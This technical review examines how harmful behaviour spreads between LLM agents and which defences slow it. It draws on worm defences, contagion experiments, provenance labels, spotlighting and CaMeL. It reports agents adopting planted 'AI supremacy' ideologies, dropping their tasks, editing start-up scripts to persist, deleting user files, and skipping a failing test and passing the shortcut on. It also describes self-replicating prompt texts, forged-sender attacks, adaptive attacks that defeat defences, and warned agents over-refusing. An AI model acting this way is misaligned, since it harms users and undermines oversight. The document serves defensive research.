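Software diversity reduces the number of computers that a single attack can compromise. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* that when computers run identical software, an attack that works on one works on all of them. They proposed randomizing details that don't affect what a program does. As a demonstration, they altered a compiler so that programs set aside a random amount of extra memory, which defeated a simple attack that relied on a fixed memory layout.

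In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer and colleagues (2003) applied the argument to the software market. They held that Microsoft's dominance exposed whole economies to cascading failures, and suggested that no operating system should exceed half of the installed base in a government or critical industry. The report's publisher, a trade association, had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, which made the report easy for critics to attack.

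In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Schneider and Birman made the more substantial objection that many attacks exploit poor configuration, and that administrators find it easier to configure one system well than several. They favored a single platform combined with automatic randomization like that of Forrest and colleagues.

A 50% cap would probably have done little to slow Slammer. In the model behind *Internet Quarantine*, a worm's growth rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so halving that number doubles the doubling time. Slammer would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5, still far too fast for anyone to respond. But the cap would have spared half the machines and made other defenses easier. Defenders using a blacklist against Code Red would have had 40 minutes to react instead of 20.

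Rare software offers little protection by itself. Software that ran on only 20,000 machines was once an unattractive target for worms, because random probes seldom found one of those machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* estimates that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour.

It also matters which machines run which software. O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On Achieving Software Diversity for Improved Network Security Using Distributed Coloring Algorithms*, simulated ways to assign software packages so that neighboring machines run different ones. On a network drawn from a university's email logs, combinations of assignment methods withstood attacks better than any single method. The equivalent for agents would be to alternate model families along the paths that work usually takes, instead of assigning them at random.

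All of these arguments work best if the different programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on one million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but at least two of them failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers tended to go wrong on the same ones.

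Diversity still helped considerably in the experiment. Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three of the programs, averaged over every possible trio, would have failed about 19 times less often than a single program. The improvement would have been much larger if the programs had failed independently. Model families may well have more in common than the students' programs did, since developers train them on overlapping text.

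Text also crosses between model families more easily than a worm does between operating systems. The adoption probability between two operating systems is usually zero, because a worm written for one can't run on the other. Every model can read agent 1's note, so a second family's resistance to it depends on how its models behave.

### From computers to agents

Most parts of the worm problem have a counterpart among agents:

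| In a computer network | Among agents |
|---|---|
| Host | A session, with any memory it reloads |
| Connection | A handoff, such as a message or the reading of a shared file |
| Vulnerability | A tendency to adopt the behavior after exposure |
| Signature | A rule or classifier that recognizes text carrying the behavior |
| Blacklist entry | An order to cut off an affected agent or ignore its output |
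| Throttle | A limit on how many new recipients an agent reaches in a given time |
| Cell | A team with its own shared store |
| Patch | Further training, or a change to the standing instructions |
| Restart | A fresh context |
| Different operating systems | Different model families |

Filters and blacklists are forms of quarantine, and cells are a form of context isolation. Provenance labels have no close equivalent in the worm defenses, although a blacklist depends on knowing where traffic came from.

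A content filter works better than a blacklist because every copy of a worm looks the same. *Internet Quarantine* points out that if a worm altered itself so much that each infected machine needed its own signature, a filter would do no better than a blacklist. For a worm like Code Red, that would cut the time available to respond from two hours to 20 minutes.

Agents routinely reword what they pass on. Agent 2 might write that it "skipped the broken check", which shares almost no words with agent 1's note, so a filter for agents would have to recognize the advice in any wording. A second language model could try to do this, but it would sometimes miss the advice and sometimes block harmless messages, whereas a good worm signature rarely blocks legitimate traffic.

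Throttles and scan detectors work because worms behave oddly, contacting many unfamiliar machines and mostly getting no reply. Agent 1's behavior looks ordinary. It adds one line to a notes file that it writes to every day, and the other agents come to read it. In *Enterprise Security*, McDaniel, Sen and colleagues proposed restricting machines to their past patterns of communication, but that wouldn't stop the note either, because using the notes file is part of the normal pattern.

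Email viruses were a closer match to behavior spreading between agents, because they traveled in the same kind of message that people send. Williamson also designed a throttle for email, which relied on a virus sending messages at a much higher rate than a person does, and to different addresses. A similar limit might catch a planted payload that makes an agent message everyone it can, but it would be much less likely to catch a shortcut that spreads because it is useful.

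For shared stores, it would make more sense to limit how many agents can read a new entry at first. One other agent could read agent 1's line in the notes file, and the rest could read it only after that agent's behavior had been checked. This is close to quarantine, with the first reader's behavior as part of the check. There appears to be no published test of either kind of limit on language-model agents, so the effects on spread and on ordinary work are a guess.

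In the simulations in *Internet Quarantine*, a single probe always infects a vulnerable machine. But an agent may read a bad note and ignore it, which gives defenders more time. If only half of exposures succeed, an affected agent takes twice as long on average to affect another, so a blacklist can be twice as slow and still keep R0 below 1.

On the other hand, a patched machine stays safe from that worm however often the worm probes it, while an agent that ignored a note on Monday may follow it on Tuesday, after two colleagues have endorsed it. A patch also removes one known flaw completely, whereas a change to an agent's training or instructions usually makes the agent less likely to adopt a range of behaviors without ruling any of them out.

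An operator who runs all the agents can give each one a fresh context and new instructions within minutes. Nobody had that kind of control over the computers vulnerable to Code Red. Thousands of organizations and home users had to install the patch for it themselves, and many never heard that they needed it.

If the notes file still holds the bad advice, a fresh context has the same weakness as a restart did in 2001. CodeRedII, a separate worm that exploited the same flaw, survived restarts, much as a behavior saved to an agent's memory survives a reset. The operator should therefore stop the agents, clean the shared files and memories, and only then restart the agents.

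Agents will often pass on a behavior more slowly than Slammer did, since an agent may not read another agent's note until its next task. But a person who reviews the notes file once a day could still be too late if new agents read it every ten minutes.

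## Experiments with separate contexts and wiped memories

Giving agents separate contexts and wiping their memories are the closest equivalents to dividing a network into cells and restarting infected machines. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on how behavior spreads despite these measures. They planted an ideology or an unwanted action in one agent and recorded how far it spread.

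### Six agents in one sandbox

In the first experiments, six agents worked on one software project and took subtasks from a common queue. They shared a sandbox, which is a closed-off computing environment. One agent, the seed, could only send messages, while the other five could also run commands, edit files and keep a memory file. Each agent had 30 turns. At the end, the other five received a warning that their contexts were about to disappear and had one last turn to write down whatever mattered to them.

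A language model graded the final memory files from 0 to 3, and Papadopoulos and colleagues counted only agents that scored 3, which is a strict test. For an ideology about protecting whales, an agent scored 1 if it retold the seed's story and passed it on without adopting the cause. Such an agent would still have exposed others, so the counts may understate how far the text spread.

The researchers treated two ideologies as benign (whale protection and the moral standing of AI systems) and two as harmful (global dominance by one country and the supremacy of AI over humans). The benign ones spread among nearly all the models tested. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

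Adoption changed what the agents did as well as what they wrote. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started on software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. In runs with Gemini 3 Flash agents and the ideology of AI supremacy, agents dropped their coding tasks, copied the ideology into shared files and edited a start-up script to make the ideology persist. In one run out of 20, an agent sent commands to the cloud service that hosted the sandbox. Agents also fairly often discussed converting or shutting out colleagues who had not joined, sometimes in pairs that did not include the seed.

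These runs show that a determined agent can redirect a team through messages alone. They don't measure how often an agent would become that determined by itself, because the researchers wrote the mission into its prompt and, over several generations, selected wording that succeeded.

### Forcing the spread through one intermediary

In the basic arrangement, the seed agent could message all five colleagues. In a second arrangement, it could message only one, who could message the rest. Adoption was much lower in the second arrangement, mostly because the ideology did not spread beyond the intermediary. In some runs the intermediary did pass it on, and agents that had never heard from the seed agent adopted it.

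This comes closest in the study to a direct test of context isolation, since only the message links changed while the project and sandbox stayed the same. It supports putting a single agent between those that read outside material and those with more access. But the search had tuned the planted texts for a seed agent that messages all the other agents, and an attacker who expected an intermediary could tune them for that setup instead.

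The comparison also shows that most adoption in the basic arrangement followed from the seed's own messages. The seed spent all of its turns campaigning, whereas Agent 1 in the failing-test example writes one line in a notes file and goes back to work. The rates from a campaigning seed therefore probably overstate how much adoption Agent 1's note would cause by the same route.

### A chain of agents that lose their contexts

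In the second setting, each agent had its own sandbox. The system connected two agents at a time for ten turns each, and they could exchange messages or ignore each other. It then wiped their contexts but kept their files. Any agent that had taken up the planted text later met agents that had never seen it.

Each sandbox started with an empty memory file and an editable system-prompt file. Papadopoulos and colleagues copied the system-prompt file and its default text from OpenClaw, a widely used framework for autonomous agents.

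The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop, divided evenly among the agents that had just taken up the text, because a text that spreads well would otherwise soon have filled thousands of sandboxes. They used the share of meetings that succeeded to estimate the chance of passing the text on in one meeting.

Four of the planted texts asked for a specific action:

- creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency
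- altering a version-control tool so that it secretly marked the user's files
- deleting files from the user's home directory
- running an installation script from an unknown source

All four spread along chains of Claude Haiku 4.5 and of Gemini 3 Flash agents. Success rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed about level. Some agents stored the text about the installation script but inspected the script before running it, so they did not carry out the action exactly as told. An attempt to produce a text that would make agents leak passwords and similar secrets had some success with Gemini 3 Flash and none with Claude Haiku 4.5.

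Ideologies lasted less well, because after each wipe an agent had only what it had written down in the previous session, often in its own words. In one chain, a call for AI rights weakened into a custom of treating other agents as real. In another, a claim about the United States became a remark about the Linux software in the sandbox. The texts kept spreading at about the same rate while their content changed. Those that kept their content usually included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word.

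Wiping contexts worked much better against messages that agents had to restate than against messages they copied. A note about disabling a failing test is short and concrete, so it would probably survive restating better than an ideology does.

### What survives the wipe

The following outcomes, which Papadopoulos and colleagues report for the action texts, show where transmission failed for each kind of file.

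| Where the agent kept the text | Share of affected agents | Next agent took it up | Agent failed to pass it on | Next agent did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Ordinary file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent needs two meetings to bring the reproduction number above 1 if the text spreads in 55% of meetings, and six if it spreads in 17%. The gap between the rates is smaller among agents that tried to pass the text on. Their partners took it up about 71% of the time when it was in the system-prompt file and 55% when it was in an ordinary file.

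The file itself may not have caused the whole difference, because agents chose where to keep the text. An agent that was only half persuaded may have been more likely to put it in an ordinary file and less likely to bring it up later. None of the variations in the study locked or removed the system-prompt file. Doing so would probably slow the spread, but agents that could not edit the file might put the text somewhere else.

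Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that disabling the memory tool did not stop some agents from passing goals on through files. A wipe that covers only some of the places where an agent can write may therefore not stop goals from spreading.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a harsher wipe in a set of longer chains. Between hops, they deleted the context, the memory file and every other file except the system-prompt file. All four action texts still reached the twentieth hop.

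Reaching hop 20 is less impressive than it sounds, because there were 20 meetings at every hop and a chain ended only if all of them failed. If each meeting had succeeded just 17% of the time, independently of the others, a chain would have had about a 60% chance of lasting that long. A single line of agents, each meeting one successor and passing the text on 55% of the time, would have had less than one chance in 100,000. The result therefore depends as much on the number of meetings as on the file that survived, so limiting how many others an agent meets would also reduce the spread.

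Two of the four texts changed a lot over the 20 hops. In a follow-up test of 50 meetings each, some of the changed versions spread better than the originals. Some versions had gained the name of an agent that supposedly introduced the text, or a growing list of agents that had carried it. Nobody had verified these names, but they may have made the text look more trustworthy. This is a small example of the selection among memories that Mallen worried about, although the researchers had designed the original texts to be copied.

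A reset agent can pick up the same text again, so Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that once a text has become common, an operator would have to reset most of the affected agents at the same time.

### Differences between models, and the effect of having a task

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely resisted the action texts. Even the seed, which had the text in its system prompt, typically refused it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro became more susceptible when its system-prompt file was blank. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy in the team of six, but it was about as susceptible to the action texts as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. A model's resistance to one kind of text is thus a poor guide to its resistance to another, which matters when choosing models for a mixed group.

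The search tuned most of the texts on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which could partly explain the low rates on other models. It does not explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because a separate search aimed at that model also failed, even with a blank system-prompt file and harmless actions.

Agents with a blank system-prompt file and nothing to do were the most susceptible to the planted text. Giving agents a coding task, with more tasks waiting, reduced the spread. The transcripts suggest that this was mostly distraction, since agents that had taken up the text went back to their project files and did not mention it. The task therefore seems to have kept agents from passing the text on more than from adopting it. Giving an agent a distinct personality did not protect it, and one that played a pirate accepted the text in pirate dialect.

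Having a task would protect an agent much less against agent 1's note. Disabling the test is a way to finish the task, so an agent focused on its task has more reason to look for the note and to leave a similar one.

Idle agents are also unusual test subjects. In most of these meetings, two agents started with almost no history and a partner already connected, and the planted text was often the most interesting thing available. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that this setup pushes agents to interact. They add that real agents may exchange far fewer messages, and that they did not study the effect of long contexts on the spread.

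### A simulated social network

Behavior spread far less easily when agents met through public posts. The researchers built a private copy of MoltBook, the social network for AI agents, and let six agents fill it with posts and comments. A clean agent then logged in and found the planted text in the newest post. If the agent saved the text to its files, the system wiped the agent's context, moved the clock forward two hours and let it log in again. The researchers then checked whether it would write a post that affected the next agent.

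Some posts affected the first agent that read them, but long searches on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash found no post that spread from that agent to another. This was true even when agents had blank system-prompt files or the action was harmless. Agents trusted a post less than a direct message, and their attention was divided between it and the other posts. When an affected agent did write about the text, it mixed in ideas from the rest of the site, and little of the original instruction remained.

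The one partial success bypassed persuasion because the agent only had to run an installation script, which then overwrote its system-prompt file. This worked about 60% of the time over one hop with Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% with GPT-5.4 and not at all with Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test further hops.

The simulation may have made spread a little too hard, because returning agents often recognized the same few names and may have seen no point in telling them again. But spread also looks hard on the real network. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 MoltBook posts, after setting aside one large spam campaign, and found roughly 2,000 that tried to start something self-spreading. In the clearest case, seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the traffic. A few other agents did as the posts asked, but they stopped when the seven did. One other campaign,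 for an invented religion, continued slightly longer than its main promoter, possibly with human help.

The absence of spread on MoltBook is better evidence about ordinary conditions than the chains are, because nobody arranged for the agents to meet. But the search terms covered only open calls to copy a message, so they would have missed a habit that agents picked up from one another without announcing it.

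### A one-paragraph warning

The defense that took the least effort in the study worked best. Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph to the default system-prompt file, telling the agent that some agents carry ideas that try to spread themselves, and that it should refuse any request that asks it both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. A model wrote the paragraph in one attempt, and nobody refined it. With the paragraph in place, none of the four action texts spread.

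The researchers then searched for texts that could get around the warning. Over 15 generations, they tried more than 150 candidates against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had the warning, and gave the model that wrote the candidates full transcripts of each failure. No candidate spread beyond one hop, and the best one reached the first recipient about 5% of the time. In a few cases, the recipient carried out the action but declined to pass it on. This stopped the spread, but the agent had already deleted the user's files.

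In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded its partner to remove the planted text from the partner's system-prompt file, and some of those partners wrote themselves advice to doubt such instructions in the future. In the epidemic model, the warning lowers the adoption probability and speeds up recovery. Context isolation would prevent this faster recovery, because isolated agents can't correct each other. If enough agents have the warning, more contact between agents could reduce the spread, though the study includes no estimate of how many would be enough.

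These corrections are also troubling, because the planted text relied on the same willingness of agents to rewrite their standing instructions when a colleague tells them to. Locking the file would block the helpful edits as well as the harmful ones.

The warning worked so well partly because it described the attack precisely. Every text that spread over several hops contained an explicit request to pass it on, which is what the agents were warned to look for. Many of the texts also shared an odd vocabulary of consciousness, memory and signals, but this would be a less reliable warning sign. When the researchers removed that vocabulary, the harmful ideologies usually spread less well, but the action texts overall spread about as well as before.

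The warning would probably miss agent 1's note, as would a filter for copying instructions. A general ban on bypasses did not stop the copying in Vaid's experiment either. A paragraph telling agents that a colleague's success does not give them permission might work better.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also don't report how often warned agents refused harmless requests. The warning's wording covers messages that teams routinely pass on, such as a new server address or a change to the release date. One warned agent that had flagged a message apologized in case the message had been a genuine test. A jailbreak, text written to make a model ignore its rules, might also defeat the warning, and the search was not designed to find one.

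### Repeating the system prompt can backfire

A second test of reminders had a much less encouraging result. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had three agents play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. In each of five rounds, the players talked and then chose their moves. In some games, all three had the same default system prompt. In others, one had the default prompt, one was told to value cooperation and honesty, and one was told to win by any means, including lying.

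Before and after the game, the default player answered yes-or-no questions about its character. Chang and colleagues compared the answers on 12 traits over more than 3,500 games. They also tried inserting one of two reminders before each of the player's turns. One repeated the system prompt, and the other also added statements that matched the player's answers from before the game, for example that it is important to treat people with kindness.

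The table shows how many percentage points the player's score for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, changed during the game.

| Model | Three default players | One hostile and one cooperative partner | System prompt repeated | Prompt repeated, with trait statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
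| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Only part of this drift is contagion. DeepSeek moved by 14 points when no player had hostile instructions, so the game alone had an effect. For Llama, though, the hostile partner seems to have caused most of the change. Two of the models showed hardly any sign of adopting the trait.

Repeating the system prompt made three of the four models answer worse than they did with no reminder. Chang and colleagues think this is because the prompt leaves out traits, such as agreeableness, that the model shows without instruction. A simpler explanation may be that repeating the prompt before every turn made the agent more competitive, because the default prompt begins by describing the agent as a competitive game player and doesn't mention kindness.

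The trait statements mostly prevented the drift, with some exceptions, such as a 20-point rise in Llama's agreement that the ends justify the means. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the statements came from the same collection of questions used to measure the result. An agent that has just read that it values kindness will probably say so when asked. The scores also record only what the agents said about themselves, which may differ from how they played.

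Together with the warning against self-spreading ideas, this suggests that a reminder's content matters more than how often the agent reads it. An operator who repeats "finish the task and make the tests pass" to the six coding agents could well make agent 1's shortcut more attractive.

### Inherited work and fresh contexts

A planted text works only if it persuades the agent that reads it, but an agent that takes over another's half-finished work inherits a bad plan already under way. Wu and colleagues tested such handoffs with RogueHandoff-20, the benchmark of 20 scenarios in which agents rarely caused harm on normal tasks but often did after a handoff. Whether a fresh context would help depends on the details of the handoff.

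In each scenario, the agent had four tools. Two inspected the situation, one carried out the harmful action and one completed the job safely. A Qwen model with weakened refusals received a harmful request, made both inspections and issued the harmful command. The researchers froze the record before the command ran. They then presented the record to the agent under test as its own recent history and told it only to continue. They counted harm only if that agent issued the harmful command itself and a protected log confirmed that the command had taken effect.

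The table gives the share of scenarios that ended in harm.

| Model | Normal task | Harmful request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model labeled GPT-5.5, which the researchers accessed through a third party, showed the same pattern in a slightly different format, with rates of 0%, 21% and 53%. The evidence for a gap between a harmful request and inherited work is strongest for DeepSeek, where nine scenarios became harmful and none became safe. For Qwen, the gap is only one scenario in 20.

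The first column supports using a fresh context. The same models, with the same tools and starting situation, did harm in at most one scenario out of 20 when they began with a legitimate task and no history. If an operator discards the transcript after something goes wrong and gives the original task to a new session, the model should behave much more like those in the first column than those in the last.

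The content of the new context is just as important. If the old session writes a summary that presents the harmful goal as the task, the new session is closer to the second column, where harm ranged from 10% to 90%. A safer handover would take the task description from the person who set it and leave out the previous agent's plans.

Trimming the history is less reliable than dropping it. Wu and colleagues cut the inherited record at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of its length, and GLM 5.3 Flash did harm in 5%, 20% and 5% of scenarios respectively, compared with 40% when it received the full record. All six harmful outcomes in the shortened runs came when the cut left a complete command at the end of the record, and none came in the 38 runs where the record stopped in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. A complete command seems to influence the model more than a long argument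 for it, so operators who must keep some of the history should at least remove any action that has not yet run.

DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm with any of the shortened records, but it did no useful work either. It ran out of time in 22 of 60 runs and ended the other 38 without settling the task. If only harm had been counted, the model would have appeared perfectly resistant.

The rates for inherited work apply only to agents that were exposed to it. The inherited record is also an extreme case, because it included the original harmful request and presented the earlier agent's steps as the recipient's own. Agent 2 reads agent 1's advice as a line in a file, which probably influences it less. Wu and colleagues propose testing every combination of the observations, the plan and the unfinished command to separate their effects, but they have not yet done so.

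They also recommend that an agent recheck its authority whenever it resumes work, so that the person currently in charge has approved any action that changes something. This would keep more of the useful history than a fresh context does, but they have not tested it. Neither approach undoes changes the earlier session already made, such as disabling a test.

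## Experiments with labels that state where text came from

An agent can recheck its authority, as Wu and colleagues recommend, only if it can tell which parts of its context came from the person in charge and which came from another agent. Provenance labels supply that information, either to the model or to a program that can refuse an action. When only the model reads the labels, their effect has ranged from almost nothing to a large reduction in attacks. Labels enforced by a program are more dependable, but the program can refuse only the actions that somebody has thought to restrict.

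### Tagging messages with the sender's name

Lee and Tiwari (2024) ran an early test of a very simple label in *Prompt Infection*. They built chains of agents in which the first read an email, PDF or web page and the others, such as a summarizer and an editor, refined its output. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The document contained planted text that made each agent copy that text to the next. As a defense, Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of every message so that the recipient could tell the message from a user's request.

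The tag alone lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%. It did much better in combination with other defenses:

| Defense combined with the tag | Attack success |
|---|---|
| A special symbol that marks agents' text | 0% |
| An instruction never to modify the user's instructions | 3% |
| The user's instructions, placed around each agent's message | 16% |

The 0% is probably too good to rely on. The special symbol alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once Lee and Tiwari adapted the attack to it. They don't report adapting an attack to the combination, and they acknowledge that automatically generated attacks can get past defenses like theirs.

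A later experiment, *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), tested labels on ordinary mistakes. It used questions that a model answered correctly by itself and showed the model the same wrong draft from another agent under different labels. The table gives the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

| Label on the draft | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
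|---|---|---|---|
| No draft shown | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| No label | 28.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| From a teammate | 26.6% | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| From an unverified tool | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| From a teammate, with a note that the evidence takes precedence | 25.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

Each model answered 64 or 70 questions, and the results for its best and worst labels differed by at most three questions. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the choice of model clearly mattered more than the choice of label.

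### Spotlighting

Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting in 2024 as a defense against instructions hidden in documents. It marks untrusted text more thoroughly than a name tag does. In the version that *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes, the system encloses emails in delimiters with a random ending and replaces the spaces between words with a random short string. The system prompt includes an instruction not to follow commands in text marked this way. Because the marks run through the whole text, the model is less likely to lose track of where the untrusted part ends, even in a long document.

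Spotlighting works well against fixed attacks but poorly against people who try to get around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports tests of prompt-based defenses such as spotlighting on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle tasks such as banking and email. The benchmark's standard attacks had success rates as low as 1%. An automated search that adapted its attacks broke these defenses, and human participants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting.

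With weaker marking, even fixed attacks can get through. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested the version that uses only delimiters on three open models. Attack success fell from 26% to 23% with gpt-oss-120b, from 30% to 25% with Qwen3-32B and from 22% to 13% with Llama 3.1 70B. When there was no attack, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by at most 3 percentage points and rose for two of the models. The paper's own method, which parses tool results, cut attack success to about 0.5% or less. But with gpt-oss-120b, it also lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 62% to 48% or lower.

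Spotlighting is therefore worth adding as an extra defense because it takes little effort, but operators shouldn't rely on it for anything important. It also doesn't suit notes between agents, because Agent 2 is supposed to act on much of what the other agents write. Telling it to ignore every instruction in their notes would make sharing them pointless.

### Stronger labels, forged senders and the agent's own memory

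The wording of a label can matter a great deal when the message is an attack. In *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), an attacking agent used A2A, a standard protocol for messages between agents, to ask a target agent to install a tool that would leak a file. The target ran in one of three agent frameworks (OpenClaw, Claude Code or Hermes), each paired with five models from Chinese developers. The Claude Code results therefore don't describe Anthropic's own models.

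A weak label was one line stating that the message had arrived through A2A. A strong label identified the sender as a peer and marked the message as untrusted, and the system prompt repeated the warning. In some runs, the attacker also added a line falsely claiming that the local user had sent the message. The table gives the share of 100 attempts in which the model did not refuse.

| Framework | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Weak label, forged sender | Strong label, forged sender |
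|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 86% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 49% | 52% |
| Hermes | Not tested | 72% | 34% | 71% | 52% |

One forged line removed the strong label's advantage over the weak one in Claude Code but had no clear effect on the strong label in OpenClaw. The frameworks differ in where they place the label and in many other ways, so Han couldn't attribute the different results to any one component. An operator would have to test a label in the system that will use it.

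Han ran the tests without a label at a different time from the others, which weakens the comparison because behavior had shifted between studies. In OpenClaw, the refusal rate without a label fell from 39% in earlier tests to 16% in the new ones, possibly because developers had updated their models. However, when Han interleaved the conditions within one day, messages without a label again did worst.

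In the epidemic model, a label that cuts adoption from 84% to 28% divides the reproduction number by three. That would stop sustained spread if R0 started below 3 and the label worked equally well at every hop. But Han tested only one hop, and the request was plainly dangerous once the model had a reason to examine it critically. The wrong drafts in the question-answering experiment gave the model no such reason, which may be why labels made so little difference there. Agent 1's note about the failing test is more like a wrong draft than a request to install a leaking tool.

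An agent's own memory had a larger effect than the label. In four of the set-ups, all using DeepSeek V4 Pro, Han gave the agent a record of an earlier task of the same type. Without a record, the model failed to refuse in 40% of attempts. This rose to 81% if the record described a success and fell to 6% if it described a failure. In Claude Code, even with the strong label and no forged sender, a record of a success raised the rate from 10% to 80%. Labeling the memory itself may help. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) describes earlier tests in which the model always refused when the record of a success was labeled untrusted.

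This matters for contagion because agent 2 reads agent 1's note, tries the shortcut, sees the check pass and records that the method works. If agent 2 reads that record in a later session, it has a memory of success that a label on agent 1's original note would probably do little to counter.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a possible reason why models give labels so little weight. Chat models receive text inside role tags that mark it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. The researchers trained probes (simple classifiers) to detect from a model's internal activity which tag enclosed a text. They wrapped identical text in every tag during training, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

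They then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation with gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the probes gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% with no tags and 85% when the tags attributed the whole conversation to the user. The writing style determined how the model represented the text, even when an explicit tag contradicted it. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose with the amount of this confusion the probes measured, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

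This confusion may be especially likely with notes from another instance of the same model, because they sound like something the recipient would have written. If so, labels might work better in a mixed population of models, but these studies didn't test that.

### Labels that a program enforces

If a program outside the model enforces a label, the model's impression of who wrote the text matters much less. A test of a different defense, an output filter, suggests how much outside enforcement can help. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 500-round campaigns in which an automated attacker tried to make models leak information. The strongest defenses that relied on the model failed after 247 to 277 rounds, while the output filter let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks. A filter on agents' notes would probably do worse, because bad advice is harder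 to define than a leak.

Information-flow control applies the same principle to provenance. Every value in the system carries a record of its source and how far the system trusts it, and a program refuses an action if its inputs aren't trusted enough. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a well-known example. It builds on a design with two language models, which *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes formally. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email:

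1. A planning model, which can use tools, turns the request into a series of steps without seeing the email.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the account number.
3. The interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the steps, tags the account number as untrusted because it came from the email. Anything computed from the number keeps the tag, and neither model can remove it.
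4. Before the payment, a monitor checks the tags on the amount and the account number. If the rules require a trusted account number, it refuses.

A hidden instruction in the email can't add a second payment, because the planning model never reads the email. The email could still supply a criminal's account number, so the design also needs the tags.

The monitor would also refuse if the account number were genuine. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a similar example, in which an agent computes a reply from private notes. The reply always inherits the private tag, so the monitor refuses to send it even if no one has tampered with the agent. Operators can avoid such refusals by loosening the rules, which weakens the protection, or by asking the user to approve exceptions, which takes the user's time.

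Planning before reading also works better for tasks like paying an invoice, which takes the same steps whatever the email contains, than for coding. A coding agent has to decide what to do next based on error messages and colleagues' notes, so its plan would need to include choices that depend on untrusted text. The system must then also track how the text influences those choices. Otherwise, a note could lead the agent to skip a test without any of the note's words appearing in a command.

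### How a summary loses its source

Systems such as CaMeL track sources within one task, but an agent's memory carries text from one task to the next. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, studied what happens to information about a text's source when the text moves through memory. For example, an agent may read a web page that recommends a workflow. When the agent condenses its session into memory, the summary may describe the workflow as one that the user follows. In a later task, the agent then treats a stranger's suggestion as the user's habit. The summary may contain no suspicious words, so a filter that looks for them will miss it.

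In the tests, memories often lost the source of their content, but this didn't always cause immediate harm. In one set of memories written by a small Qwen model, 99% presented outside content as the user's history or something similar, but only 8% of the malicious cases ended in an unauthorized action. A test that counted only harmful actions would have made those memories look fairly safe.

To prevent this, Xu and colleagues propose that summarizing may preserve information but may not raise its authority:

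authority of a claim in memory ≤ authority of the least trusted source that supports it

Their ranking, from lowest to highest, is unknown sources, outside content, trusted tools, the user's history, things the user has explicitly confirmed, and the system itself. A claim can move up only if the platform has recorded an approval for the same user, target and type of action. If a model writes "the user confirmed this" into a summary, the claim's rank doesn't change.

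A program called the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall enforces the rule. It stores the source of each entry separately from the text, where the model can't edit it. When the agent proposes an action, the firewall finds the memories that support it, for example by matching an account or file name. If it can't identify which memory supports the action, it uses the least trusted one. Outside content is enough to support reading or searching, but sending an email, deleting a file, making a purchase or changing a password requires the user's confirmation.

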